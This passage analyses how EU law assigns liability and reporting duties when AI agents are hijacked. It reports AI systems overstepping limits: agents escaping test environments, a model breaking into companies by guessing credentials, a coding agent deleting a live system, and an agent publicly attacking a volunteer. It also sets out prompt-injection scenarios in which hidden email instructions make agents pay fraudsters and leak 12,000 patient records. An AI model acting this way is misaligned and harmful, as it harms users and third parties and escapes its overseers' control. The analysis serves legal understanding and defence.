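A bank in the EU could not simply copy this clause for consumers. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a bank must normally refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. A consumer whose means of payment was misused bears at most €50 of the loss, unless the consumer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. It is unsettled whether a hijacked agent's payment is unauthorised. The customer did not want the payment, but did give the agent the means to approve it, and the bank might call that gross negligence. Businesses have less protection, because the directive lets a bank and a business customer agree to share such losses differently.

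Since October 2025, euro-area banks have also had to check whether a payee's name matches the account number. That check could have exposed the fraud in Bremen, unless the wholesaler had opted out for batches of payments or the integrator had let the agent click past the warning. Restricting what agents can do can also limit the loss. Hong reports that the German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August, but users must approve each trade and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money.

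### Fault liability in Germany and France

The wholesaler has no contract with the model provider, so its claim against the provider would depend on national fault liability. Suppose the hijacked agent also emails forged payment demands to companies in its address book, and a hotel that has never dealt with the wholesaler pays the stranger €80,000. The hotel's claim against the wholesaler would also depend on national fault liability. Under a contract governed by German law, by contrast, the customer has to prove a breach of duty, and the supplier then has to prove that it was not at fault.

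| | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Section 823(1) of the Civil Code | Article 1240 of the Civil Code |
| What the claimant must prove | Injury to a protected interest, such as health or property, through the defendant's fault | Fault, damage and a causal link |
| Is lost money enough? | No | Yes |
| Does breach of a safety law help? | If the law is meant to protect people like the claimant against this kind of loss | Usually, as proof of fault |
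| Liability for employees | The employer escapes if it proves that it chose and supervised them carefully | The employer is liable even if it was not at fault |

The difference could decide the hotel's claim. In France, the hotel could recover the €80,000 by proving that the wholesaler carelessly connected an agent to its email and that this caused the loss. In Germany, the same carelessness would not normally be enough, because money is not a protected interest under section 823(1). The hotel would need another basis, such as the rule on deliberate harm, but that rule covers what the stranger did and not the wholesaler's carelessness.

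#### Whether breach of an EU law helps

A German claimant can recover pure economic loss under section 823(2) if the defendant broke a "protective law". The law must be meant to protect individuals, not only the public, and must cover the kind of damage the claimant suffered. German courts have sometimes read EU rules narrowly on this point. The Federal Court of Justice long held that the EU's approval rules for cars did not protect buyers of diesel vehicles from financial loss. It changed its position in June 2023, after the EU's Court of Justice ruled that those rules protect individual buyers.

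Of the three EU security laws, the AI Act is probably the weakest basis for recovering a company's lost money. Its rules for high-risk systems protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and an invoice agent is not normally high-risk. National law transposing NIS2 may help customers of an essential service, since Article 21 of the directive mentions the impact of incidents on recipients of the service. It would not help the hotel, because selling furniture does not bring a wholesaler under the directive.

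The Cyber Resilience Act looks more promising for the wholesaler, because Annex I is meant to protect a product's users against unauthorised changes to their data and commands. The wholesaler could rely on it against a manufacturer, but not against a provider that only supplies a model over an interface. Annex I does not apply until December 2027, and a court might decide that only authorities can enforce it.

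In France, the claimant does not have to show that the broken law belongs to a special category of protective law, since breaking a legal duty normally counts as fault. An outsider can also rely on a breach of someone else's contract if that breach caused the damage. A wholesaler in Lille could therefore sue the model provider for breaking a promise to the integrator. But in July 2024 the Cour de cassation held that the contract's liability limits also bind an outsider who relies on it, so the provider's cap would apply to the wholesaler's claim.

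Causation is hard to prove in both countries because defences against injection only reduce the chance of an attack succeeding. Suppose a better filter would have stopped 40% of similar attacks. French courts can compensate for the loss of a chance, which here might give the wholesaler 40% of its loss, or €800,000 before any cap. German courts generally don't, so the wholesaler would have to persuade the court that the filter would have stopped this particular attack, and a 40% success rate is weak evidence of that.

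#### Whose act it is

Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, explains that EU law does not treat AI agents as legal persons, which means an agent cannot be a defendant. According to the guide, responsibility for what an agent does generally rests with the company that deploys it, and liability for damage depends on control and foreseeability. For example, a developer may be liable for a design defect, and a deploying company for poor monitoring.

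German courts have been unsympathetic to companies that blame their software. In February 2024, the regional court in Kiel ruled against a business information service whose automated system had wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The court treated the publication as the service's own act because the service had chosen to publish information without human review. But nobody had hijacked that system, and in an injection case the deploying firm would argue that a criminal had caused the message. The hotel's better argument is that the wholesaler was careless to give an agent that reads strangers' email the power to send payment demands.

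The rules on employees do not fit agents well, because an agent is not a person whom the wholesaler hired. German scholars disagree about whether courts should apply the rules by analogy. If courts applied the rule in the table this way, the wholesaler could escape liability by proving that it had chosen and supervised the agent carefully.

French law has another possible route, because Article 1242 makes people liable without fault for things in their custody. Lawyers dispute whether software counts as a "thing". Custody means use, direction and control, and in 1941 the Cour de cassation held that the owner of a stolen car was not liable when the thief ran a man over. The wholesaler could compare the hijacker to the thief, but the comparison is only partly convincing, because the wholesaler still had the agent, could have switched it off at any time, and had itself connected it to strangers'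 messages.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have changed

The directive the European Commission proposed in September 2022 would have left most of these national rules unchanged. It covered fault-based claims outside contract and would have made two changes to help claimants prove them.

Under Article 3, a claimant with a plausible case could have asked a court to order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refused, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care unless it proved otherwise.

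Article 4 concerned causation. A court would have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output if three conditions were met:

- the claimant proved that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent the damage, or the court presumed a breach because the defendant had withheld evidence;
- the breach had probably influenced what the system did or failed to do;
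- the claimant proved that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage.

The defendant could have rebutted this presumption. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where the court found that proving the link was excessively difficult for the claimant.

This would have helped the hotel in France if it could first prove a breach of a suitable duty. The wholesaler might then have had to show that the missing safeguard made no difference. The directive would have helped the hotel much less in Germany, because it left each country to decide which losses people can recover. It also would not have changed the wholesaler's contract with the integrator, including the cap. Even if the directive had passed, the wholesaler in the main example would probably still have lost €1.94 million.

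The proposal stalled soon after it appeared. The EU institutions concentrated on the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive. In September 2024, a study for Parliament's research service suggested turning the proposal into a broader regulation on software liability. In February 2025, the Commission announced in its work programme that it foresaw no agreement and would withdraw the proposal. It formally did so that October.

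The Commission has since blamed national governments for the directive's withdrawal. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament in a plenary debate on 22 October 2026 that the Commission had supported the directive but met "a big reluctance by the Council", according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Both explanations are plausible. Parliament was also divided. In January 2025, Kosma Złotowski, who was drafting the internal market committee's opinion, called the directive premature and unnecessary, but the committee voted the next month to keep working on AI liability rules despite the Commission's plan to withdraw them.

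### The dispute over a new law

After several serious incidents involving agents in 2026, lawmakers asked the Commission to bring the directive back. The October debate split the centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen.

Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and wants the directive back. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, made the best case for reviving it. Soares reports that he argued that fines punish companies without compensating victims, and that fault and causation remain difficult to prove when a system makes autonomous decisions. The hotel's claim illustrates both problems. But reviving the 2022 text would not change Germany's rule on pure economic loss or remove contractual caps.

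Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do, and compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's home. The Product Liability Directive already treats software much like a charger when consumers are harmed, which weakens the comparison. Her proposal goes further than the directive by covering the testing and development of AI. That would matter to a company whose systems are damaged by an agent not yet on the market, because the company has neither a contract nor a product liability claim.

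Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right lawmaker who led work on the July amendments to the AI Act, opposes new rules. She argues that the EU already has a full rulebook, parts of which do not yet apply, and that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors. Seeing how the existing safety rules work before adding more is sensible. Her argument is weaker on compensation, because the AI Act will not give the wholesaler or the hotel a claim for damages even once it fully applies.

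According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has likewise said that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents. In the debate, Síkela made the narrower claim that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover "certain aspects" of liability.

The disagreement does not exactly follow party lines. Axel Voss, a German conservative who was Parliament's lead negotiator on the withdrawn directive, has called for an international inspection regime with liability requirements. In Jahangir's interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, names Voss as one of the lawmakers who see gaps in the law. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can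 carry out cyberattacks on their own. That framework would probably not cover an agent that pays invoices in Bremen.

No new proposal was before Parliament at the time of the debate. Only the Commission can normally propose EU legislation, and it defended the withdrawal. A majority of all members of Parliament could formally request a proposal, but the Commission may refuse if it gives reasons. Even if it agreed, the law would need the support of the national governments in the Council.

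## One attack under all the laws, and the dispute over gaps

No new liability law is expected, so companies and victims have to rely on existing rules. A hypothetical attack on a hospital shows how those rules combine.

Staff at a private hospital group in Ghent, which has a turnover of €400 million, use an office assistant through a web browser. An integrator in Helsinki, with a turnover of €1 billion, launched the assistant in January 2027 and hosts it. The integrator sends text to a model provider with a turnover of €5 billion, whose model poses systemic risk under the AI Act.

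On Friday 9 April 2027, a billing clerk asks the assistant to sort the day's messages from insurers. One email contains a hidden instruction to send the patient list to an outside address. The assistant sends 12,000 records with names and diagnoses. On Monday 12 April at 09:00, an administrator checking the mail log confirms what happened.

### Who reports what, and when

The hospital has not missed any deadlines over the weekend, because the time limits start when a company becomes aware. It calls the integrator, whose engineers confirm the attack at 16:00. For an ordinary office assistant, none of the five EU laws expressly requires that call. But without it, the integrator might not know that its other customers are in danger.

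| Latest time | Who reports | To whom | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without undue delay | Integrator | The hospital | GDPR |
| Without undue delay | Hospital | The 12,000 patients | GDPR |
| Tuesday 13 April, 09:00 | Hospital | Belgium's incident response team (CSIRT): early warning | NIS2 |
| Tuesday 13 April, 16:00 | Integrator | Finland's CSIRT: early warning | NIS2 |
| Thursday 15 April, 09:00 | Hospital | Belgium's CSIRT: fuller notification | NIS2 |
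| Thursday 15 April, 09:00 | Hospital | Belgium's data protection authority | GDPR |
| Thursday 15 April, 16:00 | Integrator | Finland's CSIRT: fuller notification | NIS2 |
| 15 May | Hospital and integrator, separately | Their own CSIRTs: final reports | NIS2 |
| 15 days after it learns of its model's part, if the incident is serious enough | Model provider | The AI Office | AI Act and Code of Practice |

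The hospital might question whether NIS2 requires its reports, because no operation was cancelled and Article 23(1) of the directive refers to incidents with a significant impact on "the provision of their services". But Article 23(3) also counts an incident as significant if it could cause other people considerable non-material damage, and a stranger obtaining 12,000 diagnoses could easily do that. The integrator has less room to argue because, as a cloud provider, it must report any suspected malicious compromise of its service's data, however few people are affected.

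The model provider may never report anything, because neither the hospital nor the integrator has to tell it about the attack.

That leaves seven filings to three authorities in two countries. Two of the filings are due from the hospital at the same hour on Thursday. The Commission's proposed single entry point, described in Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*, would let the hospital file both in one place.

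The hospital gains nothing by telling only one authority in the hope that the other won't find out. If the NIS2 authority finds a violation of the directive that can lead to a notifiable personal data breach, it must inform the data protection authority under Article 35. If the CSIRT suspects a crime, it must also advise the hospital on reporting it to the police.

### The maximum fines

The table shows the highest fine each company could face for failings connected with the attack. The NIS2 figures apply where national law sets the maximum fine at the lowest level the directive allows.

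| Law | Hospital | Integrator | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | €20 million | €20 million | €100 million |
| NIS2 | €10 million | €20 million | €100 million, if it counts as a cloud provider |
| AI Act | None | None | €150 million |
| Cyber Resilience Act | None | None | None |

The hospital and the integrator face the same maximum GDPR fine, €20 million, for different reasons. An authority could accuse the hospital of breaching the GDPR's basic principle of security, which carries a maximum of €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher. Since 4% of the hospital's turnover is only €16 million, the fixed amount applies. The integrator probably risks only the GDPR's lower maximum, because it is a processor and Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for the basic principles. For the integrator, that lower maximum is 2% of turnover, which is also €20 million.

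If the hospital is fined under the GDPR for poor security, it cannot also be fined under NIS2 for the same conduct, so the fines in its column cannot simply be added together. Reporting late to the CSIRT is different conduct and could still bring a separate fine. Under Article 32 of NIS2, failing to notify a significant incident is always a serious infringement.

The model provider's €150 million fine is the largest figure in the table but the least likely to be imposed, because the hijacking of someone else's assistant does not prove that the provider breached its own duties.

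### Who can sue whom

The patients' best claim is against the hospital under the GDPR. To defend its security, the hospital would need to explain why an assistant that reads strangers' email could export the whole patient list and send it without anyone's approval. If all 12,000 patients claimed and a court awarded each €500, the total would be €6 million.

The patients can also sue the integrator if its own security was inadequate. This claim is promising because the integrator decided whether the product would ask for confirmation before sending a large attachment. If both companies are responsible, each is liable to the patients for the full amount. The patients could also sue the model provider because it processed the text, but they would have to show that its own security was inadequate.

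The Product Liability Directive does not cover the leak itself. But a patient who develops medically recognised depression after a stranger publishes her psychiatric file could claim for personal injury if she proves that the assistant was defective. She could sue the integrator, and also the model provider if the model itself was defective.

The hospital's contract with the integrator determines who bears its other losses, such as the cost of lawyers and 12,000 letters. A cap at one year's fees would probably leave most of those losses with the hospital.

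### If the hospital installs the assistant

If the assistant is instead a program that runs on the hospital's own computers and calls the model provider directly, the Cyber Resilience Act applies to the integrator. The integrator must report the exploited vulnerability to Finland's CSIRT and ENISA. The early warning and fuller notification are due at the same times as its NIS2 reports in the original case, but the final report is due 14 days after a fix is available.

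The leak is probably also a severe incident under Article 14(5) of the European Union's act, which covers incidents that harm a product's ability to protect the confidentiality of sensitive data.

The hospital's phone call now starts the integrator's time limit for reporting. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that a customer's complaint has the same effect as the manufacturer's own discovery. If the integrator ignored the call, the hospital could report the vulnerability to a CSIRT itself, which would have to inform the integrator. The act also makes other countries more likely to hear about the attack, because the Finnish CSIRT must normally pass the report to its counterparts wherever the integrator says it sells the program.

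The integrator still avoids both of its €20 million risks. It no longer handles patients' data, so it is not a processor under the GDPR, and selling a program for others to run does not make it a cloud provider under NIS2. The Cyber Resilience Act would replace those risks with a maximum fine of €25 million, or 2.5% of turnover, but only from 11 December 2027.

In April 2027, the integrator would therefore have a duty to report but would face no fine under any of the four laws in the table. The patients would also lose their GDPR claim against it. The obvious defendants would be the hospital and the model provider, which would now be the hospital's direct processor.

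### If the hospital uses the assistant for triage

Suppose instead that the assistant reads incoming messages and decides which emergency patients a doctor should see first. Emergency triage is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. In April 2027 this would change nothing, because the rules for those uses apply from 2 December 2027. The same attack in April 2028 would have different consequences. (The rules could start later still if the assistant is also a medical device.)

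An integrator that sold the assistant for triage would have to make it resilient under Article 15, and could be fined up to €30 million if it did not. The hospital could be fined up to €15 million if it ignored the instructions or failed to supervise the assistant properly. Unlike NIS2, the AI Act does not rule out a second fine after a GDPR one. Article 99 only requires the authority to take into account earlier fines for the same activity or omission.

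The integrator might also have to report a serious incident to the Belgian authority, since the exposure of 12,000 medical files is much more likely to count as one than the leak of one company's payroll.

If the integrator clearly excluded triage and the hospital used the assistant for it anyway, the hospital takes over the provider's duties, but its maximum fine stays at €15 million. The integrator no longer faces the €30 million risk, though it still has duties under the GDPR and NIS2.

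### If the customer is a small clinic

If the hospital group were instead a dental practice with 30 employees, a turnover of €3 million and records on 12,000 patients, it would be too small for NIS2 and would not have to report to the CSIRT. It would still have to notify the data protection authority by Thursday and tell its patients.

The integrator's duties do not change, because NIS2 applies to it based on its own size and service. Finland's CSIRT would still receive the early warning on Tuesday and would have to inform Belgium where appropriate. But if the integrator were also a small company, probably no CSIRT would learn of the attack unless someone reported it voluntarily.

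The practice's maximum GDPR fine remains €20 million, nearly seven times its annual turnover. An authority could not impose anything close to that, because fines must be proportionate. Compensation is not reduced in the same way. At €500 each, the patients' claims would total twice that turnover and could bankrupt the practice. The patients' right to collect the full amount from the integrator would then matter far more than in the hospital's case, but they would have that right only if the integrator was also at fault.

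### What decides whether each law applies

The table brings the original case and its three variations together.

| Law | Customer | Integrator | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Security-related duties only for a high-risk use | Security duties only for a high-risk use | Documentation and systemic-risk duties in every version |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No duties | Duties only if the customer installs the assistant | No duties for a model supplied only over an interface |
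| NIS2 | Applies to the hospital but not the small practice | Applies if it hosts the assistant and is at least medium-sized | Applies if it counts as a cloud provider |
| GDPR | Applies in every version | Applies if it handles the patients' data | Applies if patients' data pass through its servers |
| Product Liability Directive | Not liable | Liable for diagnosed psychological injury if the assistant was defective | Liable for the same injury if its model made the assistant defective |
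| Contracts | Usually bears its own losses above the cap | Usually pays up to the cap, if it broke the contract | Usually pays the customer nothing |

None of the four laws that impose fines requires perfect security or treats a successful attack as proof that the law was broken. The reporting rules in the GDPR, NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act use much the same concept of awareness. A single precaution, such as requiring approval before the assistant sends patient records outside the hospital, would help satisfy all the security duties.

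The laws differ most in what makes them apply. The GDPR applies because the data concern people. NIS2 depends on an organisation's sector and size, the Cyber Resilience Act on how the customer receives the software, the AI Act's main requirements on what the customer uses it for, and the Product Liability Directive on the kind of harm. None of these tests has much to do with how easily a stranger can hijack the assistant or how much damage it could then do.

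The laws also differ in how they treat a company that reports an incident. Under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, reporting does not in itself increase the company's liability. The GDPR gives no such assurance, and under its recital 87 a notification may lead the supervisory authority to intervene.

In their study for the European Parliament, Graux and colleagues conclude that each of the EU's digital laws can be justified on its own, but that the laws produce duplicate or unclear requirements when they apply to the same company. They worry about too much regulation, particularly for smaller European firms. The hospital's two reports on Thursday morning support that conclusion. But in the same case, the integrator could avoid most of its exposure by selling a program instead of a web service, so the laws can overlap in one place and still leave a gap in another.

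### What the Commission has claimed

Henna Virkkunen of the Commission told Reuters on 9 October 2026 that EU rules on AI could address the risks from rogue systems. In the interview, carried by Dunya News as *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), she rejected the criticism that the AI Act is already outdated, arguing that it covers a model's whole life and requires risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring.

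In September, a Commission spokesperson similarly said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). The EU argues that the act forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of huge fines or even bans, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026).

These statements were not about injection. The spokesperson was answering a question about a proposal to slow down AI development, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had attacked outside organisations during tests. Google reported that month that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing credentials. InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026) summarises another October interview, in which Virkkunen gave the examples of agents that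 left their test environments and developers that lost control of their own systems.

Most of the Commission's critics were discussing the same incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the act is hard to apply to an unreleased model because it is product legislation, built around placing things on the market. He also pointed out that, under the Product Liability Directive, manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will.

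Neither objection helps any party in the hospital case, because the assistant and its model were both on the market and the integrator had deliberately supplied the assistant. The answer to the question about laboratory tests will not determine who is responsible for the leaked records.

### The same leak without an attacker

*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) addresses injection directly, and its examples illustrate why injection needs separate treatment. Two of the incidents it describes were not injections. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live system and caused a 13-hour outage. Two months later, an agent using OpenClaw published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. In the third incident, which was an injection, an agent read a web page with hidden instructions and sent its user's login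 details to an outside server.

The difference can matter even when the damage is the same. Suppose no email contained a hidden instruction, and the hospital's assistant sent the 12,000 records to the wrong address while trying to answer an insurer.

| | A stranger's instruction | The assistant's own mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a personal data breach under the GDPR? | Yes | Yes |
| Must the hospital report under NIS2? | Yes | Probably, because the directive also covers accidents |
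| Must the integrator report under NIS2? | Yes, however small the leak | Only if it meets another threshold, such as a possible loss of more than €500,000 |
| If the assistant is installed, what must the integrator report under the Cyber Resilience Act? | An exploited vulnerability and probably a severe incident | At most a severe incident, because no malicious actor exploited anything |
| If the use is high-risk, which part of Article 15 applies? | Mainly cybersecurity | Mainly accuracy and robustness |

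The rules for suppliers are therefore somewhat stricter when there is an attacker. Whether one agrees with a Commission official that the law can deal with rogue agents or with a critic who finds a gap, that conclusion does not necessarily apply to hijacked agents.

### Testing the criticisms against the hospital

#### Low-risk uses

Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that under the AI Act, only model providers must address the misuse of agents, while companies that supply agents have only general cybersecurity duties. But the cybersecurity duty covers only high-risk systems, so the integrator of the hospital's assistant does not have even that duty. Under Article 79, a national authority may investigate an AI system that endangers fundamental rights, but it can order corrections only if the system breaks one of the act's rules, and few of those rules apply to an office assistant.

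The hospital case shows that the AI Act alone is not enough. The Commission would have a better argument that existing rules suffice if it relied on the GDPR and NIS2. Those laws impose security duties on both the hospital and the integrator, involve three authorities and give the patients a legal claim. Article 32 of NIS2 also allows an authority to give the hospital binding instructions with a deadline, which could include stopping the assistant from sending external email. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators might similarly restrict internet access after incidents in AI laboratories, and said regulators should clarify what the AI Act allows.

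The criticism becomes more convincing again when the stolen material is not about people. Suppose a small architecture firm uses a web-based assistant from a small integrator, and a hidden instruction makes it send unpublished building plans to a competitor. The plans contain no personal data, the firm and the integrator are both too small for NIS2, and the Product Liability Directive does not compensate firms.

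Even there, the GDPR requires appropriate security for the personal data in the email the assistant reads, and a limit on attachments would protect the plans as well. But these laws do not require anyone to report the leak, and the architects must rely on their contract or national law for compensation.

#### Software that runs remotely

In April 2027, the hospital's integrator faces more legal risk as a web host than as a seller of installed software, even though the Cyber Resilience Act's exclusion of most web-based software looks like a serious gap.

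This will change in December 2027, when the act's product requirements and fines take effect. NIS2 and the GDPR regulate how an organisation protects its systems and data, but set no comparable conditions for selling a product. The gap will matter most with small web-based integrators, which NIS2 does not cover. For a large host, the difference is mainly in the kind of supervision.

#### Model providers

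Of the three companies, the model provider faces the highest theoretical fines but is the least likely to pay anything, because a leak from one hospital is probably not a systemic risk and the provider's terms of service will normally protect it from the integrator's claims.

This is defensible because the integrator could have prevented the leak with a simple limit on attachments, while the model provider did not know what the hospital had connected to the assistant. The justification is weaker when one wording defeats the model wherever customers use it, because only the provider can retrain the model, and each integrator's separate liability gives the provider only an indirect reason to do so. Integrators can put pressure on the provider by choosing a more resistant model, but only if they can compare test results.

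#### Whether guidance would be enough

Gardhouse and Oueslati want technical standards for high-risk systems to cover agents, and they want AI Office guidance for providers of the most capable models. Despite their article's title, they do not ask for a new law on agents. The standards and guidance would both be useful in the triage variation, but neither would apply to the integrator of an ordinary office assistant, because high-risk standards do not bind it and the guidance would be for model providers.

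More staff at the AI Office would not change much for the hospital either. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Brando Benifei told Soares that the office also needs political backing, resources and expertise. The extra staff and support could affect how well the EU handles the next escape from a laboratory, but Belgium's data protection and cybersecurity authorities would do most of the investigating in Ghent, with help from their Finnish counterparts.
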